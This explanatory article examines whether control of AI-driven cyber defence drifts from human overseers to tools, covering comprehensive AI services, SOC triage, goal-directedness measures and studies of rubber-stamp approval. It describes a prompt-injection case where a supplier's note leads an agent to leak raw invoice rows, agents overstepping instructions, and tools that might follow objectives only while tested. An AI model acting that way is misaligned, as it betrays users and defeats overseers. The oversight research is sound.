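# How the direction of defensive work can drift from human overseers to AI tools

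## Defensive AI services and the people who direct them

A defensive AI service is an AI system that does a stated protective task, such as sorting security alerts, patching software, or cutting an infected machine off from a network. Computer security already relies on early versions. One proposal for living safely with very capable AI relies mainly on such services to defend against human attackers and AI systems that have escaped control, while people keep setting the goals and making the decisions. In practice, people might not keep that control. Attacks are fast, alerts are numerous, and people tend to trust a machine that is usually right, so human approval could become a formality and the tools could end up directing the defence.

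### Advanced AI as a set of services

K. Eric Drexler, who was better known for his early work on nanotechnology, made the proposal in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. He describes AI systems as products of research and development that perform tasks, which he calls services. If engineers keep automating tasks, including those of AI research, the range of services grows towards covering whatever people want done, including the development of new services. Drexler calls this comprehensive AI services, or CAIS. It would have the breadth that people expect of artificial general intelligence, but no single machine would have all of it, and he denies that such a system of services adds up to one agent. He was arguing against the view that then dominated the study of AI risk, in which a highly intelligent machine is a single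 rational agent that improves itself and pursues its own goals.

The scheme also includes agents. In an earlier talk with the same title, *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), Drexler said that many of the services people want are agents, such as self-driving cars, because they plan and act in the world towards a goal. In his view, agents are products that people can order or do without, and it matters that their tasks and goals are bounded.

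Drexler explains the word "service" through machine translation. A system takes in text, produces text in another language, and the episode ends. Good translation takes knowledge of history and human motives, and of chemistry if the book is about chemistry, so a superb translation system might know more about the world than any person does and still only translate. Developers who optimise it for quality and efficiency remove computation that does not serve the translation, and Drexler concludes that even superhuman knowledge of the world need not lead to strategic behaviour. A service in his sense delivers "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". These bounds limit its task, permissions, resources and time, but not its knowledge or skill.

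Translation is an easier case than network defense, though. A bad translation has no effect until somebody reads it, whereas a defensive service works on a live network, against an opponent who supplies part of its input, and some of its outputs are actions. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a closer example, an alert-sorting agent built on a locally run language model. The agent may only read data, must mark each alert "escalate" or "close" with a reason, and logs every decision. All 12 of its actions in a test on synthetic alerts stayed within policy. That is little evidence of reliability, but the agent is a concrete example of bounds that an engineer can write down and ordinary software can enforce.

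### The claim about defence

Drexler's case for defence depends on broad AI capabilities arriving as services before anyone builds a dangerous agent of similar ability. People could then use those capabilities for defence while nothing comparable opposes them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had warned of a machine with "superpowers" in fields such as hacking and strategy. Drexler points out that Bostrom defined a superpower as a capability well beyond that of the rest of civilisation combined. A superintelligent agent that appears in a world already full of equally capable services therefore has no superpowers, and the defenders could exceed its resources for intelligence, planning and equipment by any margin they liked.

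He lists four preparations. First, AI systems play attackers and defenders against each other in simulations whose designers make the physics favor the attackers and give the defenders far more resources. Second, people deploy the resulting security services, generously equipped, before a threat appears. Third, defenders keep monitoring physical capabilities to estimate the most an untrustworthy actor could do. Fourth, they keep enough force ready to prevent it. If these preparations work, the world could coexist with superintelligent agents whose values differ from ours, without first solving the problem of giving a machine the right values.

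Drexler leaves fast tactical moves to machines and expects people to stay in charge of strategy, making slower choices among excellent options that advisory services draw up. He also thinks people would probably prefer security systems that are reliable and unobtrusive. But unobtrusive systems are harder for people to direct because people seldom notice them.

He calls the argument an abstract sketch, sets aside "thorny" questions about what people would perceive and want, and leaves open how powerful, nervous governments would make the transition. He also grants that today's nominally defensive systems often have offensive uses, which is why one state's preparations alarm its neighbours.

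The technical half of Drexler's claim looks stronger now than in 2019. In the final of the 2025 AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA under a strict ban on human help, the competing systems found 54 of 63 planted software flaws and produced accepted patches for 68% of the ones they found, at an average cost of about $152 a task. They also found eighteen unknown flaws in real open-source code. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, takes these results as a reason to let such systems run unsupervised in some settings. But because the contest excluded people, it provides no evidence for the other half of the claim, that people would go on choosing. That evidence has to come from a workplace where people and defensive tools already share the decisions.

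### One alert, from detection to containment

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's systems and responds to attacks. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) describes the usual division of labour, in which tier 1 analysts sort incoming alerts, tier 2 analysts investigate, and tier 3 analysts hunt for hidden threats and do forensic work. Their central tool is a SIEM (security information and event management) system, which gathers logs from across the organisation and applies detection rules to them. Other software runs prepared responses.

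*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes between events, adverse events and incidents. An event is any observable occurrence that involves computing assets, such as a login. An adverse event is one with a negative consequence. An incident actually or imminently jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information, or violates law or security policy. Deciding whether an adverse event is an incident often takes further analysis, so a person or a tool has to make a judgement.

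Suppose a public web server sends forty error messages in one minute to a single outside address, which may belong to an intruder guessing the names of hidden pages. A rule matches the pattern and the SIEM raises an alert. No person approves this step, but people chose the rule and set its sensitivity, and they usually choose broad rules because they fear missing an attack. Software then adds context about what the server does, how much the business depends on it, and whether the address appears on lists of known attackers.

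The next step is triage, deciding whether an alert is harmless or needs action. An analyst closes or escalates the alert, or a tool proposes one of these and the analyst confirms it. This is the first point at which a person may approve anything. The forty errors might come from the company's own security scanner. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) calls this a benign trigger, meaning that the rule matched correctly but the activity was legitimate, and the analyst needs local knowledge to recognize that. Treating harmless activity as an attack (a false positive) wastes a colleague's time on a needless escalation. Treating an attack as harmless (a false negative) is worse at triage, because the closed alert may never get another look.

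Tsegai and colleagues measured how often AI triage makes the worse mistake, which is missing an alert that belongs to an attack. They replayed a recorded four-day attack and gave language-model agents 1,247 alerts, 225 of which belonged to the attack. Agents organised in five common ways missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts, depending on the design. Often the agent had searched for related activity, found no records, and closed the alert, although it may only have looked in the wrong place. In the researchers' own design, one agent challenges each proposed verdict and another judges the dispute, requiring stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. Agents using this design missed seven attack alerts (3.1%) and sent 18.4% of all alerts to human analysts.

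The 3.1% may not carry over to a messier network, because 220 of the 225 attack alerts in that sample came from two rules about web-server errors, and neither rule fired on harmless traffic. The 40% also looks worse than it did, because with hindsight, an analyst who escalated everything from those two rules would have missed five attack alerts.

When a tier 1 analyst escalates an alert, the next step is to find out whether the intruder got in, which accounts and machines the attack touched, and how far it has gone. A person may approve the declaration of an incident, but nobody normally signs off the smaller choices before it, such as which logs to search and which explanation to test first. Some designs give all of this work to software. *AgentSOC* (2026) proposes a system that adds context to the alert, generates several hypotheses about the attack, checks which are feasible on the actual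 network, ranks the possible responses, writes a plan, compares it with policy and executes the approved actions. None of these steps explicitly involves a person, and whether "approved" means that an analyst agreed depends on how the organisation wrote the policy.

Containment means stopping the attack from spreading by blocking the address, suspending a stolen account, or isolating the server. Most people are thinking of approval at this step when they speak of human control. Containment can be expensive, since isolating the server may take the company's shop offline. The next steps are removing whatever the intruder left behind, deciding to reconnect the server, and signing off to close the incident. A person may approve each of these too, as well as a proposal to change the detection rule so that the next forty errors raise no alert.

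### In, on and over the loop

Human overseers of a system like this have two jobs, to prevent unintended harm and to authorise consequential actions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the first to aviation and the second to the debate over autonomous weapons. Both roles are called "human in the loop", which causes a good deal of confusion.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, offer a cleaner test based on what happens if the person does nothing. A person is in the loop when the process cannot produce a decision without that person's contribution, which they compare to a gate. A person is on the loop when the process reaches a decision by default but the person can stop or change it, which they compare to a switch. If the analyst goes to lunch with a proposal to isolate the web server on the screen, the first arrangement leaves the server online an hour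 later, and the intruder may still be there. Under the second, the server has been taken off the network, so customers can't use the shop.

A person "over the loop" sets policy beforehand and reviews results afterwards. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) credit the label to a taxonomy by Singh and Szajnfarber and defend the arrangement for AI agents that take long chains of small actions. They argue that approving each action would defeat the purpose of having the agent, and that reviewing only the overall pattern catches harm too late. They propose a document that sets out rules, values and conditions for calling a person back in. The agent works within it, and the person revises it after inspecting what happened.

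*A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) instead treats human control as a quantity, H = 1 − A, where A is the system's autonomy on a scale from 0 to 1, and places tier 2 analysts on the loop. The formula captures a real trade-off, but it obscures the difference that matters to an SOC, which is whether the system waits or acts while the analyst is at lunch.

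All three positions have known weaknesses. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, list rubber-stamping under heavy throughput for the person in the loop, fading vigilance for the person on it, and late discovery of individual harms for the person over it. They recommend mixing the positions according to the stakes. Ghanem does this action by action, asking mainly how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether there is time for a competent review:

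| Defensive action | Most automation Ghanem would allow | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Add context to alerts and rank them | No person in or on the loop | No action on the network; audits of how the ranking shifts |
| Block an address for a limited time | Person on the loop | Automatic expiry, rate limits, later checks of a sample |
| Isolate a production machine | Person on the loop | Tested automatic restoration; otherwise a person approves each case |
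| Retrain a detection model | Person approves each case | Prior decision by the accountable owner |
| Widen the tool's authority, disable a control, sign off an incident | People decide | None: always a human decision |

The top row is the debatable one. Ranking alerts changes nothing on the network, and Ghanem elsewhere counts alert triage in general among the tasks ready for more autonomy. But closing an alert changes nothing on the network either, and the miss rates that Tsegai and colleagues found all come from closing alerts.

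### The drift objection

Direction here means whose aims actually steer the outcome, regardless of formal roles. The objection to Drexler's scheme is that direction can drift from people to tools even while people fill every human position. Baum and Laux count a mandatory sign-off as a gate "however routine", so by definition an analyst who approves everything unread is still in the loop, but they warn that holding the position is not enough for effective oversight. On the drift view, organisations let tools act early because attacks move faster than people can respond, let tools choose which alerts people see because there are too many to read, and stop checking because the tools are mostly right. Each concession is reasonable, but nobody decides whether to accept them all together. Eventually the tools put together the account of what is happening and start the action, and a person signs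 off without really choosing among excellent options.

This claim is about what happens in practice, so evidence can count for or against it. It gains support if reviewers approve deliberately planted bad proposals about as often as good ones, if analysts hardly ever look at anything the tool did not show them, or if a team can no longer do acceptable work when the tool is down. It loses support if approvals follow the quality of the proposals, if analysts regularly ask for other evidence and options, and if a change in the organisation's stated priorities promptly changes what the tools do. A low override rate is weak evidence by itself, because it can result from either an excellent tool or an inattentive reviewer. Ghanem wants an accountable person to decide in advance which reversible actions a machine may take at speed. This can look like drift to the analyst, who no longer directs those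 actions, but the organisation still directs them if the accountable person understands the limits and continues to revise them.

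## How to tell whose goals a defensive operation pursues

A security team's official goals are easy to find because they are written down. To find the goals the team actually pursues in its responses, an outsider has to look at what its people and tools do, and at what they would do in different circumstances. Goal-directedness means choosing actions for their effect on an outcome, and choosing differently when the effects change. The second condition excludes accidents. A server that happens to crash whenever an intruder reaches it protects the data behind it, but it isn't goal-directed, because it would still crash if crashing exposed the data.

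### Goals as a way of predicting behaviour

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) described three ways to predict what a thing will do. The physical stance uses the laws of physics. The design stance assumes that the thing works as its makers intended, which is how most people predict an alarm clock. The intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent that will act on the beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its situation. Dennett holds that anything whose behaviour the intentional stance reliably predicts really has beliefs and desires.

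Even a lectern can be described as a rational agent, since it behaves exactly like one whose only wish is to stay where it is. Dennett answers that this description gives us no new predictions, because we already knew the lectern would stay put. Treating a chess computer as a rational agent does give new predictions. A player who assumes it is trying to win can rule out most of its legal moves without knowing anything about its program. People are free to adopt this stance or not, but Dennett holds that whether its predictions come true is an objective fact.

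An analyst could apply the stance to a whole security operation and correctly predict that it will protect the payment database. The prediction would come true whether the people or the tools were directing the operation, so it can't show which of them is.

### Goals as a cause of behaviour

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy, the rule that turns information into actions, if its actions influenced the world differently. A rock that fits a pipe perfectly stops water well, but it is not an agent under this definition because it would not grow if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, since it would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive.

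They turn this into a procedure and illustrate it with a mouse on an icy track of three squares. The mouse starts in the middle and moves the way it intends 75% of the time, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse starts heading left after the experimenter lowers that probability to 0.1 and lets it learn of the change, its policy depends on where the cheese is. A further experiment separates ends from means. When the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, it stops adapting to the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a way to get the cheese.

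The same experiment would help show the goal of a tool that isolates infected servers. Suppose the intruder has a second route to the data, so that isolating a server no longer protects anything, and the tool has this information. A tool that aims to protect data will try something else, while one that aims for a high count of isolated servers will keep isolating them.

Kenton and colleagues also found that their procedure gives the wrong answer when a human and a robot share one goal, because it assigns all their decisions to a single agent. A security team that shares its AI tools' goals is in much the same position, and one can find out who directs the team only by making their goals differ.

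### Degrees of goal-directedness

The causal definition gives a yes or a no. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a measure of degree, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which goes back to Dennett's idea of prediction. One picks a candidate goal, written as a utility function U, and asks how much better one predicts the system's decisions by assuming that it pursues U than by assuming that it chooses at random:

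MEG(π, U) = max over q in Q(U) of E[ Σ ( log q(D | I) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here π is the system's actual policy, D is a decision, I is the information available for it, and n is the number of options. The sum runs over the decisions, and E averages over what happens when the system follows π. Q(U) is a set of model policies, one for each attainable level of success at U, each as random as possible while still reaching that level. Because the set includes mediocre policies, a system that pursues its goal poorly can still count as goal-directed.

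If a mouse sees cheese on the left or right with equal probability and goes towards it 80% of the time, the best model policy does the same. The average logarithm of the probability this policy gives to the mouse's choices is −0.50. Guessing at random gives −0.69, so MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. The arithmetic would be the same for a tool that isolates or spares servers, if half the servers are infected and the tool makes the right choice for 80% of the infected ones and 80% of the clean ones.

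A system scores zero for any goal it cannot affect. Its score also falls when the goal becomes easier, because success is then weaker evidence that the system was pursuing it. By this reasoning, blocking an attack that almost any policy would have blocked is little evidence of what a tool is for.

An SOC would struggle to use MEG directly. The calculation requires running different policies in the environment, so the team's logs are not enough. The score also depends on which variables the investigator chose, and it can be misleadingly low if the system steers towards something those variables leave out. MEG describes behaviour only in the situations that arose. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions like Kenton's might separate a system's true goals from those that correlate with them.

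Ability is another complication. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the use a system makes of the capabilities it has:

GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

R is the system's average performance, R₀ is that of random choice, and R* is what the system would achieve if it fully used its abilities. R* was estimated from subtasks. Models had to build towers from blocks whose heights they could measure only roughly, and they took fewer measurements when measuring was one step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems, but it is still useful to distinguish lacking an ability from not using it. An AI investigator that closes an alert after one empty search may be unable to work out where else to look, or it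 may be able to but not do so.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied both the behaviour and the internal activations of an agent that had to reach a goal square on a grid. When they added a key that opened nothing, the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. The model's activations let them decode a rough map of the agent's position and the goal. They argue that behaviour alone is not enough to identify a system's goals, partly because a system with the wrong goals might behave well whenever doing so served those goals.

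Some philosophers doubt that there is anything objective to measure. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, ask whether a mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and find no general way to tell such goals apart. They add that when several agents respond to one another, the calculations quickly become intractable. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that whether a system has agency depends on where one draws its boundary and which causal variables one picks. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this would make agency a property of the observer's perspective, not of the system. Kenton and colleagues accept some of this relativity, since their own procedure can label the same variable a goal or a means depending on what else is in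 the model.

These doubts are a bigger problem for deciding whether a tool is an agent than for comparing how much the outcomes depend on the people's priorities and how much on the tool's. For the comparison, an investigator can choose and state the boundary, the outcomes and the period in advance. Investigators may prefer different boundaries, but they should get the same answer from the same set-up.

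### Organisations as agents

An SOC's priorities are often not those of any one person. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Christian List draws on his work with Philip Pettit to set three conditions for an intentional agent. It must represent how things are, represent how it would like them to be, and be able to act on both representations. Firms, courts and states can meet these conditions. List argues that we should take this literally because economists and political scientists cannot explain what firms and states do without treating them as agents, and we should provisionally accept what our best explanations require. A group can be an agent even if its members disagree deeply about its aims, as long as treating it as one still explains what it does overall.

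This works less well when rivalry between members decides the outcome. If the heads of security and sales fight over every outage, knowing which manager is on duty may help you predict the response better than knowing the company's goals.

List applies the same conditions to AI systems, which complicates the claim that "the organisation" directs its defence. A company could meet all three conditions while an AI tool held most of the information and took most of the actions. The company would then be directing its defence even if no person's aims made any difference. Drexler's scheme needs people to direct it, so a test has to change the priorities of actual people, such as the executives who set policy and the analysts who apply it.

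### The intervention test

Work on meaningful human control, an idea from the debate over autonomous weapons, supplies half of such a test. In the version that Baum and colleagues adopt, a system tracks a reason if changing the reason would change the system's behaviour. *Meaningful human control* (2021) compares this to the mercury in a thermometer, which rises and falls with room temperature. *CARE Drive* (2026) applies the idea to AI models that make driving decisions and checks whether those decisions respond to explicit human reasons. The other half of the test is to change the tool's goal while keeping everything else fixed. *EVOKE* (2026) calls this "goal intervention" and uses it to train language-model agents.

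Suppose a retailer has always ranked stopping intruders above keeping its online shop open. An investigator records how the operation handles a set of incidents. The executives then reverse the ranking and brief the analysts, while the tool keeps its old objective. In a second test, the people return to the old ranking and an engineer gives the reversed one to the tool. The investigator reruns the incidents after each change and counts those that end differently from the original run, for example with a server left online instead of isolated. The two counts are comparable because both changes reverse the same ranking.

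Suppose that out of 100 incidents, 4 end differently when the people's priorities change and 61 end differently when the tool's objective changes. Changing the tool's objective then affects about fifteen times as many outcomes as changing the people's priorities. The two counts need not add up to 100, because some incidents may change in both cases and others in neither.

The count of 4 incidents that ended differently can mislead. People and language models both vary from one run to the next, so the investigator should also repeat the original run with nothing changed. If 3 incidents end differently anyway, the people's priorities may have had no effect. Analysts also remember incidents, so the investigator should use comparable teams or comparable incidents instead of replaying the same ones to the same people. The count also ignores how serious each incident was. If the 4 are the ones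 that would have closed the shop for a week, the people may be directing what matters most to them.

An older measure uses information theory. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) defines the human share of responsibility as the fraction of the uncertainty about the final action that remains after the automation's contribution is known. An analyst who always accepts the tool's proposal scores zero, which seems right, but one who ignores the tool and tosses a coin gets the maximum score, even though a coin toss serves nobody's priorities. The intervention test would catch this, because changing what the executives wanted would not change the average result of the tosses. A later paper, *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023), notes that measures of this kind assume a system whose statistics stay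 constant over time. Drift is a change over time, so detecting it with these measures would require comparing separate periods.

### Incident time and policy time

The 4 and the 61 come from a test in which nobody may change the tool's settings during the incidents. Kenton and colleagues distinguish between interventions made before agents choose their policies, which the agents can adapt to, and those made afterwards, when the agents keep the policies they already have. In an SOC, the settings are normally fixed during an attack that lasts minutes or hours (incident time). Over weeks and months (policy time), people can rewrite the rules, retrain the tool or replace it.

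Suppose the investigator leaves each change in place for six months, lets everyone respond as they normally would, and then runs 100 similar incidents. These numbers are invented too:

| What the investigator changes | Incidents that end differently in incident time | Incidents that end differently after six months |
|---|---|---|
| The people's priorities | 4 | 57 |
| The tool's objective | 61 | 8 |

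The first row rises because the staff rewrite the tool's settings to fit the new ranking. The second row falls because they notice that the tool is following the wrong ranking and correct it. In this operation the tool directs the work from minute to minute, but the staff set its direction from month to month. If drift had gone far, the right-hand column would look much like the left, because new priorities would never reach the tool and nobody would notice a wrong objective.

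Baum and colleagues use a similar distinction between proximal reasons, which bear on the next action, and distal ones, such as plans and values. Their example, taken from earlier work, is a self-driving car that brakes and merges perfectly but ignores its owner's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. By contrast, an SOC that passes in policy time follows the broad priorities of its people, even though they have little say in any one response.

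Correcting a tool after six months is soon enough if the damage can be reversed. For example, if the tool blocks too many harmless addresses, someone can unblock them. But six months is too late if the tool destroys the only copy of a database on the first night.

### Three hard cases

The 61 does not prove who directs the work. Read carelessly, the same test would make a thermostat the director of the heating, because turning its dial changes the temperature of the room. Dennett treats the thermostat as about the simplest intentional system worth considering, and notes that the same device could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Kenton and colleagues say that a thermostat is not an agent by itself, because it would go on switching the heater as before if someone rebuilt the heater to cool the room. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the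 change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent.

The 61 shows the retailer which objective the outcomes follow, but not which people or process put it there. A language-model tool may still differ from a thermostat. Kenton and colleagues count humans as agents because humans adapt when they learn that their actions have new consequences, and they can learn this by being told. A tool that changes its plan after reading a note that isolation no longer works passes the same test without a redesign.

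A firewall rule that blocks all outside connections to a certain service has no goal apart from what it does. An engineer can edit the action, but there is no goal to swap, so the second half of the test does not apply. Like the rock in the pipe, the rule will keep blocking connections even if the company moves its customers onto that service. The person directing the rule is whoever would rewrite it if that happened.

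The hardest case is a tool that still carries out the policy of people who have left. Suppose two engineers set up a response tool to isolate any machine that shows signs of ransomware, because the company had no backups at the time. The company now has good backups, but the engineers have left and nobody remembers the reason for the setting. The tool and the engineers once formed a system that would have adapted to the backups, but that system relied on the engineers to change the setting.

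If new priorities from the current executives still make no difference after six months, the current organisation does not direct the tool. If the tool only compares a number with a threshold, nothing directs it, and the company is still following an old decision. But if the tool weighs different responses and adapts when the attacker changes course, direction has passed to the tool. It is then pursuing a goal that it did not form itself and that perhaps nobody at the company still holds.

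### Drift, delegation and hostile aims

Deliberate delegation, of the kind Ghanem recommends for fast, reversible actions, can produce the same figures as drift, 4 and 61. It differs from drift because someone chose to delegate and people's priorities still take effect in policy time. A policy document proves only that someone made that choice. It shows who has formal authority (the right to decide), which can differ from real authority (effective control over what happens). The six-month test also has to record who changed the tool, because a vendor's update can replace the tool's objective without the customer deciding anything.

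A tool that has acquired aims opposed to its makers' is a different problem from drift. Baum and colleagues allow that an AI agent may have inherited or developed dispositions that diverge from what its principal specified. Both counts in the test might then be low, because outcomes would follow neither the people's priorities nor the objective the engineer typed in. An incompetent tool would also give low counts, so one would need to ask Everitt's question of whether the tool could have done better. A capable tool might also follow its assigned objective only while being tested, so a good result is weaker evidence against hidden aims than against drift.

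Drift can happen even when the tool follows its written objective exactly, because the people who should be revising that objective may have stopped doing so.

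## When human approval is a decision and when it is a rubber stamp

An analyst who approves a tool's proposal to isolate a server may have examined the case and agreed, or may have clicked out of habit, and the log looks the same either way. The difference lies in what the analyst would have done with a bad proposal. A useful measure therefore compares how often a reviewer rejects bad proposals with how often the same reviewer rejects good ones:

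discrimination = P(reject | bad proposal) − P(reject | good proposal)

Suppose a tool makes 1,000 proposals, 20 of them bad, and two reviewers each reject 30, so both have an approval rate of 97%. The first rejects 16 of the 20 bad proposals (80%) and 14 of the 980 good ones (1.4%), which gives a discrimination of about 0.79, the difference between the two rates. The second picks 30 at random, which on average rejects 3% of each kind and gives a discrimination of 0.

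Youden's index, which medical statisticians use to grade diagnostic tests, can also grade a reviewer. It is the share of bad proposals the reviewer rejects minus the share of good ones the reviewer rejects. A perfect reviewer scores 1, and someone who approves everything or rejects everything scores 0. The share of bad proposals caught is not enough by itself, because someone who rejects everything catches them all. The index doesn't account for how much harm each kind of mistake does. A reviewer who rejects 99% of bad proposals and 20% of good ones scores 0.79, as does one who rejects 80% of bad proposals and 1% of good ones. A security operations center might want the first reviewer for wiping machines and the second for blocking addresses, so it needs to know both rates as well as the score. The index also covers only the proposals that reach the reviewer, so it doesn't measure any control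 a tool has through choosing them.

### Approval rates for coding agents

The best public figures on how often people approve AI actions come from coding agents, AI systems that write software and run commands on a developer's computer, because their makers log the permission requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported that users accepted 93% of requests from the company's own agent, Claude Code. A few months later, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the rate at 97%, which the company took as a sign that many users approve by reflex.

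They may well do so, but both invented reviewers above also approve 97% of proposals. Most commands are routine, and a careful person would approve nearly all of them. However, someone who rejects 3 proposals in 100 can catch at most 3 bad ones. If 1% of proposals are bad, that person could catch them all, but if 10% are bad, at least 70% of the bad ones are approved. Anthropic gives no figure for how many ordinary prompts users should reject.

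The rise from 93% to 97% is just as ambiguous, partly because the prompts may have changed. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, so the prompts they still see exclude those commands.

An AI reviewer at OpenAI has an even higher approval rate. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that reviews requests from OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to act outside its restricted environment. It approved 99.1% of real requests. It also denied 90.3% of synthetic requests in which the agent overstepped its instructions, and 99.3% of those in which an attacker had planted instructions in text the agent read. If nearly all the real requests were good, its discrimination on overstepping was about 0.89. Synthetic cases may be easier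 to spot than real ones, but these results show that a reviewer can approve 99% of requests and still tell good requests from bad ones.

Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits before starting work. People who approve commands with little review evidently still scrutinize the agent's plans, which fits Drexler's expectation that they would keep the strategic choices. But *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites research in which experienced developers assumed an agent would do what its plan said. Their careful review of the plan does not protect them if a later command departs from it.

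### Experiments with bad proposals

Testing how reviewers handle a bad proposal requires showing them one. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it, while Anthropic's automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

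Anthropic did not publish how often these testers rejected ordinary prompts. If they rejected about 3%, as its users do, their discrimination was about 0.11. It also fell as sessions went on, with testers blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, only slightly more than the 3% of ordinary prompts that users reject.

The company was arguing for a new default. The testers also worked in a throwaway environment where they lost nothing if a file was deleted, so developers may guard their own projects better. But some evidence from real use is consistent with the experiment. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may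 have differed in other ways.

In Anthropic's earlier test, the automatic check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses the company examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Users know what they consented to, so a person who reads the prompt carefully could catch these cases. Anthropic advised against replacing careful human review with the check on high-stakes infrastructure.

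Reading an approval prompt carefully only helps if the prompt contains the relevant facts. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, and a normal prompt does not show that the agent copied the raw rows into the file several steps earlier.

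They gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, and varied how much the prompt showed. Their counts give these scores:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests rejected | Safe requests rejected | Discrimination | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% | 0.37 | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 0.47 | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's original restriction and a full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 0.55 | 38.6 s |
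| The same facts, arranged to show the combined consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 0.62 | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The further gain from arranging them could be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the adjusted difference in unsafe approvals runs from 20 points fewer to 4 points more. Better review also took about twice as long as review with the short prompt, which matters to an analyst with a full queue. Half the requests these reviewers saw were bad, so they had far more reason to stay alert than an analyst who sees one bad request a week.

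*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports another experiment, in which participants approved 96 of the 238 overreaching actions (40.3%) that they saw in ordinary permission prompts. Across the three experiments, human reviewers caught between 14% and 76% of bad proposals, so we can infer very little about how well an operation is protected from the fact that a person approves each action.

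*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that approval prompts that told the user too little played a part in 31 of 290 reports of things going wrong. For example, a prompt to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. In 80 of the reports, the user had switched approval off, often to avoid hundreds of prompts a session.

A rejection must also stop the action. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that an approval step may only record a click that could not have changed the action. It recommends tracing a proposal from start to finish to check whether a rejection blocks every route and whether an altered action needs fresh approval. The author's own approval queue failed this audit. A reviewer who spots every bad proposal has no effect if the rejected actions run anyway, so discrimination should be measured by which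 actions ran rather than by what the reviewer clicked.

### When deferring is rational

Approving without checking can be a sensible choice. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models a superior with the formal authority to choose a project and a subordinate who looks for one. All the projects look alike until someone investigates, and some are bad enough that neither person would pick one blindly. The superior has probability E of learning what each project is worth, and the subordinate has probability e.

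If the superior is informed, she chooses the project she likes best. If only the subordinate is informed, he proposes his own favourite, and she approves it because she expects to gain something from it and might choose worse herself. If neither is informed, nothing happens. The subordinate therefore in effect decides with probability (1 − E)e, where E is the probability that the superior is informed and e is the probability that the subordinate is. If e is 0.9 and E falls from 0.8 to 0.1, that probability rises from 18% to 81%, even though the superior's formal authority has not changed.

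How much she loses depends on how far their interests agree. Call her best possible profit B, and let α be the share of it that she can expect from his favourite project. Before subtracting the cost of investigating, she can expect

EB + (1 − E)eαB

When α is 0.9, the same fall in E lowers her expected profit by 0.13B, from 0.96B to 0.83B, and the time she saves may well be worth more than that. When α is 0.3, her expected profit drops by 0.51B, from 0.85B to 0.34B.

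She stops investigating when the benefit of a little more effort, (1 − αe)B, no longer justifies that effort. A more capable subordinate lowers this benefit. With α at 0.9, raising e from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts it from 0.55B to 0.19B. If the subordinate is a defensive tool, drift can occur without laziness or poor judgement by its overseers. Each improvement in the tool's capability gives them a good reason to check less, even though its objective has come no closer to theirs.

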